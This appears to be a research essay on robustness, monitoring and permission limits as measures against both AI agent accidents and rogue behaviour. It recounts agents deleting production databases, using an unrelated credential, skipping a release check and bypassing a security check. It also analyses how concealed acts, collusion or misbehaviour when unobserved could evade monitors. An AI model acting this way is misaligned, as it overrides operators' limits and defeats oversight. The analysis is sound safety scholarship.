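# Robustness and monitoring measures that reduce both present AI accidents and future rogue behaviour

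## Accidents, rogue behaviour and the measures meant to reduce them

Developers try to keep AI systems from doing harm by training them to cope with unfamiliar inputs, monitoring what they do, and restricting what they can access. Some of these technical measures may reduce both accidents and rogue behaviour. An accident is harm that nobody, including the AI system, was trying to cause. In rogue behaviour, a system knowingly acts against its operators' limits or wishes in pursuit of some goal, possibly while hiding it. Both happen today, but the graver worry about rogue behaviour is that people might be unable to regain control of later, more capable systems. Experts differ greatly on how likely that is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 of them. Companies already have commercial reasons to prevent accidents, so a measure that worked on both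 risks would also give them some protection against the larger danger, even if they didn't agree on its probability.

### Two clear cases and an unclear one

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to move a website. He also used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases and keeps a file recording which ones exist. He had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform treated his existing infrastructure as absent and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file across. The agent unpacked it, replaced the current file with it, and then ran a command that destroys everything the file lists. The file now listed a live platform for online courses, so the command erased two and a half years of coursework and the automatic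 backups. Amazon, the cloud provider, restored the data about 24 hours later. Grigorev blamed himself in his account of the accident, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post on the alexeyondata newsletter. Nothing in it suggests that the agent was pursuing any goal other than the cleanup he had asked for.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case of rogue behaviour in which a model bypassed a security check to continue its task, and stated in its reasoning that it was doing so. Its goal was only to complete the task. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* makes the general point that agents with a broad enough goal and access to real systems can cause damage without an independent agenda.

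Accidents and rogue behaviour differ in whether the AI system causes harm knowingly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw much the same distinction between mistakes, where an AI system causes harm without realising it, and misalignment, where it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid, lacks the information that a line needs maintenance, and burns the line out. They use "know" very broadly, to include biases that training has made instinctive and harm that the system doesn't try to hide. They also warn that real cases will often be mixtures of the two.

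The data loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, was probably such a mixture. An agent from the programming tool Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can try changes safely. It ran into a problem with a login credential. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a block of cloud storage, using a digital key it had found in an unrelated file to authorise the deletion. The storage turned out to hold the live customer database. The deletion also removed the backups, though the cloud provider later recovered the data.

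Part of this is plainly an accident, since the agent guessed wrongly about what it was deleting. But nobody had asked for a deletion, the key came from a file unrelated to the task, and Crane says the project's settings contained explicit safety rules. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, attributes the loss to a misinterpreted task, whereas Computing's headline is *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent's "confession", which Crane obtained by asking it to explain itself, is weak evidence for either view, because a language model produces such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation in front of it, and models have some tendency to appease the person asking. A record of the reasoning the model wrote before the deletion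 would be better evidence, because it could show whether the agent had noted that the step was off limits.

Much of the grey area consists of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists this as one of four reasons an agent might do something dangerous, along with an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads, and a misaligned model with a goal of its own. In one example, adapted from the company's incident log, a software release failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The agent may have had no aim beyond the release, but it got around a limit it had met, so the episode is a mild case of rogue behaviour and not an accident.

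Average test scores do not reliably distinguish erratic behaviour from a coherent and more worrying pattern. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes an automated audit that averages a model's conduct over about 2,400 simulated investigations. When the company tried the audit on test models, some of them dangerously misaligned, it needed human reviewers to distinguish some of the misaligned models from ones that were merely unreliable.

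### How a language-model agent works

All these agents are built on a neural network, a large mesh of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between the units, known as weights, determine what the network produces. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes an error. This takes weeks or months and produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular task. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers train it to imitate good answers, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well and penalises those that score badly. The score may come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. Developers do not write the final behaviour down as rules, and they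 cannot fully predict it. A faulty score can also teach the model the wrong behaviour. In reward hacking, a model earns a high training or test score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

A trained model by itself only produces output such as text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with software, called scaffolding, that turns some of the text into action. The model receives a goal and usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. It then writes a command, such as one to open a file, search the web or change a database. The scaffolding executes the command and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next command. This loop may run for minutes or days. An early misreading can carry through many later steps, and a step can take effect before anyone has seen it. The damage a bad step can do depends largely on the access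 the agent has.

### What each measure does

Robustness means continuing to behave as intended on unfamiliar, unusual or hostile inputs. Problems often start with distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The system may become incompetent, or it may stay competent but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Developers try to improve robustness by widening the range of training situations and by adversarial training, in which they construct inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to handle them properly. Adversarial training depends on having specific examples of failure, so attackers and developers end up in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a cat-and-mouse game.

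Monitoring means watching a system's actions, written reasoning or internal activity to detect and stop trouble. A monitor may be a person, a simple filter or another AI model, and it can log anything suspicious, block it, alert someone or shut the system down. A monitor's recall is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless behaviour that it flags. Anthropic tested an automatic check that blocks agents' actions but does not change their inclinations. The check let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, a recall of 83%, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from ordinary work. The sample of overeager actions is small, and the company has had to collect such cases one by one.

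Alignment work tries to make a system's goals match what its developers and users intend. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. These ratings are an imperfect measure of good conduct, and models trained on them sometimes flatter the user. Fully successful alignment would remove the motive for rogue behaviour, but accidents would still happen, because an agent with the right goals can mistake a live database for a copy.

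Permission limits restrict what a system can do, whatever its inclinations. The strictest form is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from affecting anything outside it. Sandboxes are hard to maintain and poorly suited to jobs that require acting on the outside world. Another form is to ask a person before each risky step. By Anthropic's count, users of Claude Code accepted 93% of such requests, and over time they stopped reading them closely. Anthropic's alternative lets agents read files and edit within the project freely, but sends potentially more damaging actions, such as system commands and web requests, to the automatic check. In August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this would become the standard setting on most of its plans.

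### How the two concerns came to share a research programme

In 2016, public discussion of AI accidents focused on superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that such scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. They proposed studying accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design, in ordinary machine learning. They expected the same problems to matter more as systems grew more capable and autonomous. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (August 2016) described long-term concerns as mostly like short-term ones, but with more damaging results.

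Amodei and colleagues set out five problems with the help of an imaginary cleaning robot, and sorted them by where the design goes wrong:

- The designer may choose the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because that is quicker (a negative side effect), or switches off its own vision because its reward depends on finding no mess (reward hacking).
- The right objective may be too expensive to check often. The robot cannot ask the owner about every stray object before throwing it out (scalable oversight).
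- The learning itself may go wrong. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or carries habits from an office onto a factory floor (distribution shift).

They called all of these accidents, but some would now count as rogue behaviour. Another of their examples of reward hacking is a robot that hides when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes. Hiding would be rogue behaviour if the system were capable enough to recognise what its owners wanted.

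The paper also gave an early warning that a measure to prevent accidents could make rogue behaviour worse. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot by the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the present state of its surroundings, *sᵢ*, and their initial state, *s₀*. The robot would then have a reason to avoid breaking the vase, but also to resist every other change, including changes made by other agents, such as people. A somewhat better penalty compares the future under the robot's current behaviour with the future if it had stayed passive, which excludes changes that would have happened anyway. But passivity is hard to define, since suddenly doing nothing could mean dropping a heavy box the robot is carrying. A further idea, similar to a permission limit, was to penalise the robot's capacity to affect its surroundings, so that it would avoid bringing a bucket of water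 into a room full of electronics even if it never meant to use the water.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which shared two of its four authors with the 2016 paper, divided the field by the kind of protection needed. Robustness now meant withstanding hazards, from deliberate attacks to rare events such as a stop sign printed on a shirt. Monitoring meant identifying hazards, including malicious use and hidden functions inside a model. Alignment meant building models that represent and safely pursue hard-to-specify human values, and systemic safety meant using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. The adversaries in the sections on robustness and monitoring were mostly people who tamper with inputs, misuse a system or plant a hidden flaw in it. The paper suggested that building systems to withstand an adversary's worst case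 might also prepare them for rare natural events. One measure could thus serve two purposes, though the second was not yet protection against the system itself.

### A test with two conditions

A measure addresses both accidents and rogue behaviour only if it reduces accidents now and there is separate reason to think it will still work on a more capable system that may be trying to defeat it. Separate reason is needed because a fall in the accident rate is measured on systems that were not trying to defeat the safeguard. Shah and colleagues note that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary. For misalignment, they draw on computer security and treat the AI system as an untrusted insider.

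The repairs that Grigorev made after losing his database show that a measure can prevent accidents without stopping rogue behaviour. He switched on deletion protection, which blocks delete commands until someone turns it off, and he pointed out that anyone can do so from the command line. This guards well against a slip, but an agent with the same access and a reason to delete the data could disable it. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands and now carries out every destructive step himself. This restriction works whatever the agent's goal, provided the agent cannot reach the commands by another route or mislead him about what a plan will do.

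Anthropic's automatic check is harder to judge. Anthropic argues that blocking the dangerous action is the right defence whether the cause is a mistake or a misaligned model, but it tuned the check on overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because those were the examples it had. There are measurements of how the check handles accidents, but the case that it would also reduce rogue behaviour rests mainly on its design. The check does not receive the agent's own justifications, so the agent cannot use them to get a dangerous action approved.

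Evidence on present harms is generally firmer than evidence on future ones, which relies more on theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Theory can explain which part of a risk a measure should reduce and why the effect might carry over to a stronger system. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single change, though usually in conditions simpler than real use. Measurements across successive models can show whether a failure shrinks or grows with capability. Investigators can also reconstruct agents' actions and reasoning, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Records of everyday use can show how often things go wrong outside tests.

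## Theory: why one measure might reduce both risks, and why it might not

An agent that cannot reach a live database will not erase it, either by mistake or on purpose. Much of the theoretical case for measures that reduce both accidents and rogue behaviour generalises this observation. The first objection is that a system with a goal of its own might look for another way to reach the database.

### The risk equation

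Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took a formula from general risk analysis and applied it to AI:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and its size in the equation depends on how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. The owner of a chemical plant can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals (a smaller hazard), building far from towns (less exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (less vulnerability). The multiplication sign means only that the factors interact, so the equation can't be used to calculate a numerical risk. It is mainly useful for separating the places where a safety measure can act.

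Hendrycks and Mazeika match hazard, exposure and vulnerability to branches of safety research. In their scheme, alignment makes the AI system itself less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure by identifying hazards, and robustness reduces vulnerability. In the same terms, a permission limit mostly reduces exposure. Measures that reduce exposure or vulnerability are good candidates for reducing both risks, because they don't require anyone to know in advance whether the danger will come from a confused agent or a disobedient one. The PocketOS case shows that the two can be hard to tell apart even afterwards.

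A longer version of the equation divides the result by people's ability to cope. Grigorev and PocketOS both got their data back from a cloud provider, which kept the damage small. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that if people lost control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope might be zero, and the risk would then have no upper limit. Backups are therefore excellent protection against accidents and minor rogue acts, but they may offer no protection against such a loss of control, which is the case that causes most concern.

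Hendrycks and Mazeika's running example of a measure with several uses is anomaly detection. A detector compares a system's inputs or behaviour with what is normal for it and flags anything that looks different. A person can then review the case, or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. The immediate benefit is fewer accidents from distribution shift. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that anomaly detection can also help reveal a model that is gaming a faulty objective or has developed unexpected abilities. They write that it "could possibly" help detect deception by an AI system in the future.

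In a co-written post for the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks makes a bolder version of this case, imagining a watchdog that detects rogue AI agents with plenty of time to spare. The post also lists objections: detection is useless if the system is already almost unstoppable, it doesn't remove any inclination to deceive, and researchers had paid little attention to anomalies that an adversary deliberately makes look normal. The last objection weakens the argument from overlap the most, because a detector that works well on undisguised anomalies may never have been tested on disguised ones.

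Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability raises the same difficulty. The factors in the equation are more or less separate for an ordinary hazard such as a chemical leak, which doesn't seek out the workers without protective clothing, but a threat seeks out whatever exposure and vulnerability remain. If an engineer closes nine of the ten routes by which an agent could reach a live database, accidents that happen upon a route at random should fall by about 90%, but an agent searching for a route still has one.

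Closing the nine routes would still help somewhat against such an agent. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that removing vulnerabilities makes an attack harder, so adversaries are less likely to try, any attempts they make are weaker, and they may be pushed towards behaving better. They consider this a more realistic aim than a perfect defence. However, this means the same engineering work may reduce accidents by a large, measurable amount and rogue behaviour by a smaller, unknown amount.

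### Nines of reliability

Reliability engineers often count in nines. If an event goes well with probability *p*, it has *k* nines of reliability, where

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

A process that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has four. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. For most products, there is a point at which customers are satisfied and further nines aren't worth their price. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, have no such point because even one failure is too many. If we assume for simplicity that catastrophes happen at random at a constant rate, another nine would make civilisation last ten times as long on average.

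The required reliability can be very high. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) supposes that an operation, such as a company deploying an AI system in a new setting, happens a million times. Critch calculates that even a 55% chance of no disaster would require each operation to be at least 99.99994% safe on average, or 6.2 nines.

The formula is the same for accidental and deliberate failures, so any measure that adds nines of reliability appears to help with both. But *p* is usually estimated from past performance under particular conditions. Critch asks how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times when it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting, and the setting keeps changing. The problem is worse if the system can distinguish the controlled setting from the real one.

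### Indirect benefits

Safety research might reduce future risks even if particular techniques stop working on future systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is simplistic to require every safety project to directly prevent a specific failure. Accidents in complex industries have many contributing causes, including rushed schedules, weak safety teams and operators who have learned to ignore alarms, and research can improve these conditions too.

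Research that makes monitoring cheaper now makes it more likely that the designers of future systems will include it, because they will weigh each safety feature against its price. A company that already runs logs, permission checks and shutdown procedures for its agents also has staff who know how these fail, and it does not have to invent them during an emergency. Timing also matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. They warn that the designers of many early Internet protocols did not plan for security, which has caused problems ever since.

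Another indirect argument is that work on present risks could draw more researchers into safety. Hendrycks wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* for ordinary machine-learning researchers because he wanted more than a third of that community to work on safety. He thought that topics relevant only to hypothetical future systems would never attract so many, and that researchers who had not been persuaded to address existing risks would be even harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones. He also argued that a larger community would make safety methods cheaper and produce the many small improvements that a few specialists could not.

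These arguments are plausible, but they are hard to test and would justify almost any project described as safety work. As a check, Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring whether a method also makes models more capable in general. In their data, more accurate image classifiers also tended to be better at detecting anomalies, so some of the apparent progress in safety would have come anyway with ordinary progress in AI. They suggest counting only the improvement beyond that, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also more easily act destructively.

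### Competence and goals

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) build on this last point to argue that better generalisation can be useless or even harmful. They distinguish incompetence in unfamiliar situations from goal misgeneralisation, such as when agents in one experiment kept collecting keys after they had run out of boxes to open. Work on robustness often aims to reduce the incompetence.

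Their argument is easiest to follow for a system that plans with two learned models. A transition model, *p*(*sₜ* | *sₜ₋₁*, *aₜ₋₁*), predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. A reward model, *p*(*rₜ* | *sₜ*), estimates how good that state would be. The system predicts the results of many possible plans with the transition model, scores them with the reward model, and carries out a plan with a high score.

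Suppose such a system controls a cleaning robot, and its reward model has learned to score how clean the room looks rather than how clean it is. With a poor transition model, the robot misjudges distances and knocks over a lamp. A better transition model prevents that accident, but it also lets the robot predict that sweeping the dirt under the rug will earn the same score as removing it, with less work. The robot has become more reliable at getting what its reward model favours, which differs from what its owner wants.

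A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how large the effect might be. Suppose a system acts competently in an unfamiliar situation with probability *c* and, independently, has a wrong goal there with probability *g*. It fails through incompetence with probability 1 − *c* and competently pursues a wrong goal with probability *c* × *g*. Raising *c* from 90% to 99% cuts incompetent failures from 10% to 1% but, if *g* stays at 5%, raises competent pursuit of a wrong goal from 4.5% to 4.95%. That small increase may be worth accepting overall, but the harm in each case could grow by much more than the frequency, because a more competent system can do more with a wrong goal.

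The main question is whether training that raises *c* also lowers *g*. It could if the wider range of training situations includes some in which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour, so that the developers' scoring favours the right one, but it need not if both goals still lead to the same actions throughout training. Ngo and colleagues also leave open how far existing neural networks without an explicit planner contain goals of this kind. The argument establishes that a system can be robust without having good goals, but not how often this happens.

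Pursuing a wrong goal is rogue behaviour only when the system knows that its operators would object. Ngo and colleagues expect more capable models to acquire that knowledge as part of what they call situational awareness, the ability to use facts about themselves and their circumstances, such as which behaviour their supervisors are looking for.

The case for robustness is stronger when developers apply it to the systems that judge or monitor the agent. Hendrycks's post describes an AI system that optimises a score given by another AI model, which stands in for human values. If the scoring model is easy to fool, the optimiser will exploit its flaws. If those flaws are hard enough to find, doing the task properly may become the easier way to get a high score. A more robust scorer or monitor limits what an agent with a wrong goal can achieve, whereas making the agent itself more robust helps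 it pursue whatever goal it has. The post lists the objection that two AI systems able to reason about each other might collude, in which case a robust scorer would offer no protection.

Penalising the misbehaviour that supervisors catch has a related weakness. Ngo and colleagues warn that a model may learn to behave better, or it may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed. Either would produce the same fall in observed misbehaviour, so an observer needs an independent way to estimate how much the supervisors are missing.

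### What a monitor's record can prove

An example, again with invented figures, shows how much depends on that estimate. Suppose a company's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, 100 of which contain an accident. A monitor has a recall of 95% on accidents and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It flags 95 of the accidents and misses 5. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Reviewers therefore receive about 1,095 alerts, of which fewer than one in eleven is for a real accident.

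The monitor is still valuable. Without it, 100 accidents in a million sessions mean four nines of reliability. If reviewers act on every real alert in time, 5 accidents remain, or 5.3 nines. In general, a monitor whose alerts always lead to successful intervention adds −log₁₀(1 − recall) nines, so 90% recall adds one and 99% adds two. If false alarms tire reviewers so much that they dismiss a fifth of the real alerts, they stop 76 accidents instead of 95, and the gain falls from 1.3 nines to about 0.6.

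The company can check the monitor's recall on accidents because people usually discover accidents in other ways. A customer complains or a file is missing, and an engineer can look up whether the monitor had flagged the session. A successfully concealed rogue act produces no complaint, so the company has to stage such acts to estimate recall on them, and staged acts may be easier to spot than real ones.

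Now suppose that the monitor is also watching for rogue acts, and that reviewers find none among the alerts. Let *q* be the true rate of concealed rogue acts per session and *r* the monitor's recall on them. The probability that a given session produces a genuine alert is *q* × *r*, and the probability that *n* sessions produce none is

(1 − *qr*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nqr*)

This probability falls to 5% when *nqr* is about 3. With 95% confidence, then, a clean record rules out only rates above

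*q* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)

If reviewers see no rogue acts in a million sessions, the limit is about 3 per million with 95% recall, 30 per million with 10% recall, and 300 per million with 1% recall. The last figure is three times the accident rate in the example. If recall on concealed acts is close to zero, the record provides almost no evidence about how often they happen, however long it is. A company could in principle make up for low recall with more sessions, but a monitor with 1% recall would need 95 times as many to give the same assurance as one with 95% recall.

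By the same formula, an operator would need about 5 million clean sessions to confirm Critch's 6.2 nines (a failure rate of 0.6 per million) with a monitor that missed nothing, and about 500 million with one that caught 1% of failures.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the rate is constant and that sessions are independent. Ngo and colleagues describe a model that behaves as intended most of the time and misbehaves only when it predicts that nobody will detect it. For such a model, past low-stakes sessions are weak evidence about a future high-stakes session. The model would also choose acts that it predicts the monitor will miss, so the relevant figure is the monitor's recall on those acts.

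### Adding a second layer

People often respond to an imperfect safeguard by adding another. Hendrycks and Mazeika list this practice, defence in depth, among the design principles that make dangerous industries safer. Its value depends on whether the layers miss the same problems.

Suppose that two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 10% × 10% = 1% of the actions, so the second layer adds one nine of reliability. If both layers miss exactly the same actions, the pair misses 10%, and the second layer adds nothing. Of the 100 accidents in the earlier example, the pair would miss 1 in the independent case and 10 in the overlapping case. An engineer cannot determine which case applies from the layers' separate miss rates.

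Accidents fall into the shared blind spot only by chance or for ordinary reasons, such as developers building both layers from the same model or testing them on the same examples. An adversary has a reason to aim for it, so the joint miss rate can rise towards 10% even if each layer still catches 90% of what the adversary does. An adversary that knew the blind spot well and acted only within it could do more damage, because each layer's 10% miss rate describes a wider mix of actions and would no longer apply.

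Layers that use different information or work by different means therefore protect better together than we would expect from their separate scores. Two monitors that read the same text might fail for the same reason, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and a permission limit that blocks the agent's access to a database are unlikely to.

### False security and faster deployment

A measure that prevents accidents but fails against rogue behaviour may still do harm. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) warn that techniques that work on present systems but do not generalise to more powerful ones "could yield a false sense of security" and cause trouble later. They also think that solutions that do generalise could make future AI safer, and that working out which ones will is an important research problem in itself.

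The harm comes from how people respond to the measure. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, which contain 100 accidents and one rogue act that nobody notices. A new technique cuts the accident rate tenfold but does not affect rogue behaviour. If the company changes nothing else, it now has 10 accidents and one rogue act, which is an improvement. If the good results encourage it to run ten million sessions, it has 100 accidents and ten rogue acts, even though its accident rate per session is still a tenth of what it was.

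Critch's low opinion of robustness research rests partly on an expectation of this kind. His 2020 post scores ten research areas on how much contributions to them help with existential safety, by which he means preventing AI from posing risks to humanity at least as grave as extinction. It separately scores how neglected each area was or would be. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective. He gave out-of-distribution robustness, the study of how systems cope with distribution shift, 1 out of 10 for helpfulness.

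| Research area, as scored by Critch | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |

Critch gives two reasons for the 1/10 score. Progress on robustness will mostly help companies put more AI into use sooner, and researchers in the area seldom think deeply about society, so they are collectively blind to the effects of what they help to build. Critch separately explains the low neglect scores by arguing that firms will pay for this research anyway, because they cannot sell unreliable products.

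In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the claim about faster use. He said Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level *X*, so that research would bring the release date forward without making the released system more reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If they release a system when reliability plus speed reaches a total *Y*, for example, reliability research would lead to released systems that were slower and more reliable. Critch replied that he did hold roughly the view Christiano had attributed to him, because reliability matters so much in real deployment decisions that treating it as the only factor is nearly correct. He added that he was saying only that robustness research contributed little directly to humanity's long-term fate, not asking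 anyone to fear it for speeding things up.

Critch's assumption seems too strong for today's agents. Grigorev and PocketOS both gave agents access that turned out to be unsafe, presumably because the agents were useful. That looks more like trading reliability against usefulness than applying a fixed standard of reliability. But two small firms are weak evidence of how a large developer decides to release a model, and both views can be partly right.

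Christiano also objected that robustness research basically tries to ensure that a system in use keeps a property that developers can test for only in training. The property could be that the agent never deletes the wrong files, or that it never acts against its operators. Christiano thought many people believed that much of the expected harm from AI comes from behaviour that developers would have recognised as bad if they had seen it in training. If they are right, robustness in this broad sense is central to preventing rogue behaviour. Critch could still answer that much of the actual research is narrower.

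Critch's table also separates whether a measure reduces risk from whether it needs more research. He rated interpretability, which means understanding how models work internally, as very helpful, but expected others to have taken it up by 2030. The fact that a measure is not neglected is no evidence that it fails to reduce risk. A measure that every company adopts for commercial reasons might do a great deal of good and still be a poor choice for a donor's next grant.

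Firms also have a stronger commercial reason to reduce accidents than to prevent rogue behaviour. Customers notice accidents and complain about them, so firms have a reason to reduce them, at least until the complaints stop. Customers would not see that a monitor caught only 1% of concealed acts, so they could not complain about it. Similarly, Hendrycks's post rates adversarial robustness as important and not very neglected overall, but describes work on longer-term threats, such as unforeseen kinds of attack, as underexplored.

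### Where agendas, reviews and surveys stand

Literature reviews tend to stress how much the two concerns have in common. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) analysed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers from up to November 2023 and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The most frequent was noise and outliers in data, followed by lack of monitoring. The least frequent was undesirable behaviour, which includes theoretical work on uncooperative or superintelligent systems. They conclude that the usual division between near-term and long-term problems may be too simple, because ideas such as adversarial robustness matter on several timescales.

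The review shows that researchers share vocabulary and technical problems, but it does not test whether a solution to one problem works on the other. The search also favoured some topics, because it selected papers containing variants of "safe", "robust" or "align" and left out most preprints and online forums, where much of the discussion of rogue AI takes place. Most of the work filed under lack of monitoring concerned privacy or the opacity of models, which differs from watching what an agent does.

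Agendas written by committees endorse the whole set of measures. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) began as a draft by Dawn Song, Yoshua Bengio and six other scientists, and incorporated comments from more than 100 participants at an April 2025 conference, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It adopts defence in depth as its model and describes technical solutions as necessary but not sufficient. It divides technical research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. Because these areas follow the stages of a system's life, the agenda can include a method without settling whether it works against mistakes, deliberate misbehaviour or both.

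A 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first uses better oversight and robust training to produce an aligned model. The second uses monitoring and access control to limit the harm if the first fails. Largely the same kinds of measures prevent accidents, but Shah and colleagues design the second line for a model that may act as an untrusted insider.

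The best available source for a ranking is a survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 responded. They asked each respondent to rate only familiar areas. Respondents scored importance by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored tractability by how strongly they agreed that spending about $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question.

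| Research area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 23 | 4.57 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Robustness to underspecification | 26 | 4.17 | 3.67 | 6 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
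| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 65 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

Monitoring agents scored well on both importance and tractability, and its nine raters agreed unusually closely. Access control, the area nearest to permission limits, scored even higher on importance but low on tractability. It therefore sits in the middle of the table because raters doubted what $10 million could achieve, not whether access control would help. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, an agenda from the security company Irregular, has a similar split. Its most cost-effective priorities are shared resources, assessment protocols and incident-response practices, while its most important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research.

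The survey ranked the two kinds of robustness far apart. Research on perturbations mostly studies small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model err. Underspecification usually means that the training data leave several behaviours open, which is closer to the problem of wrong goals that Ngo and colleagues describe. The ratings are too few and too varied to show that specialists value robustness more when it bears on goals. Only four people rated perturbations, and if one of them had given two points more on each question, the area would have moved from 65th place to 44th. The six who rated underspecification disagreed widely. The result for monitoring is firmer, but the survey asked about severe harm without distinguishing accidents from deliberate acts by the system.

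## Experiments on unfamiliar and hostile inputs

Training data can leave unclear which goal a system should pursue. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play the game from the images on the screen. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated a wide variety of levels, so the network couldn't memorise a sequence of moves, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

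For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had apparently learned to move right, which had earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, placing the coin at random in a different share of the training levels for each. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. The variety of levels had already made the earlier agent skilful, but it did little to teach it to pursue the coin, because the coin's position never varied. This partly answers the theoretical question of whether training for competence also corrects goals. It can, if some training situations distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

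The amount of variety needed in training differs from case to case. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training did not stop the agent from using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line faced a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

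### A definition

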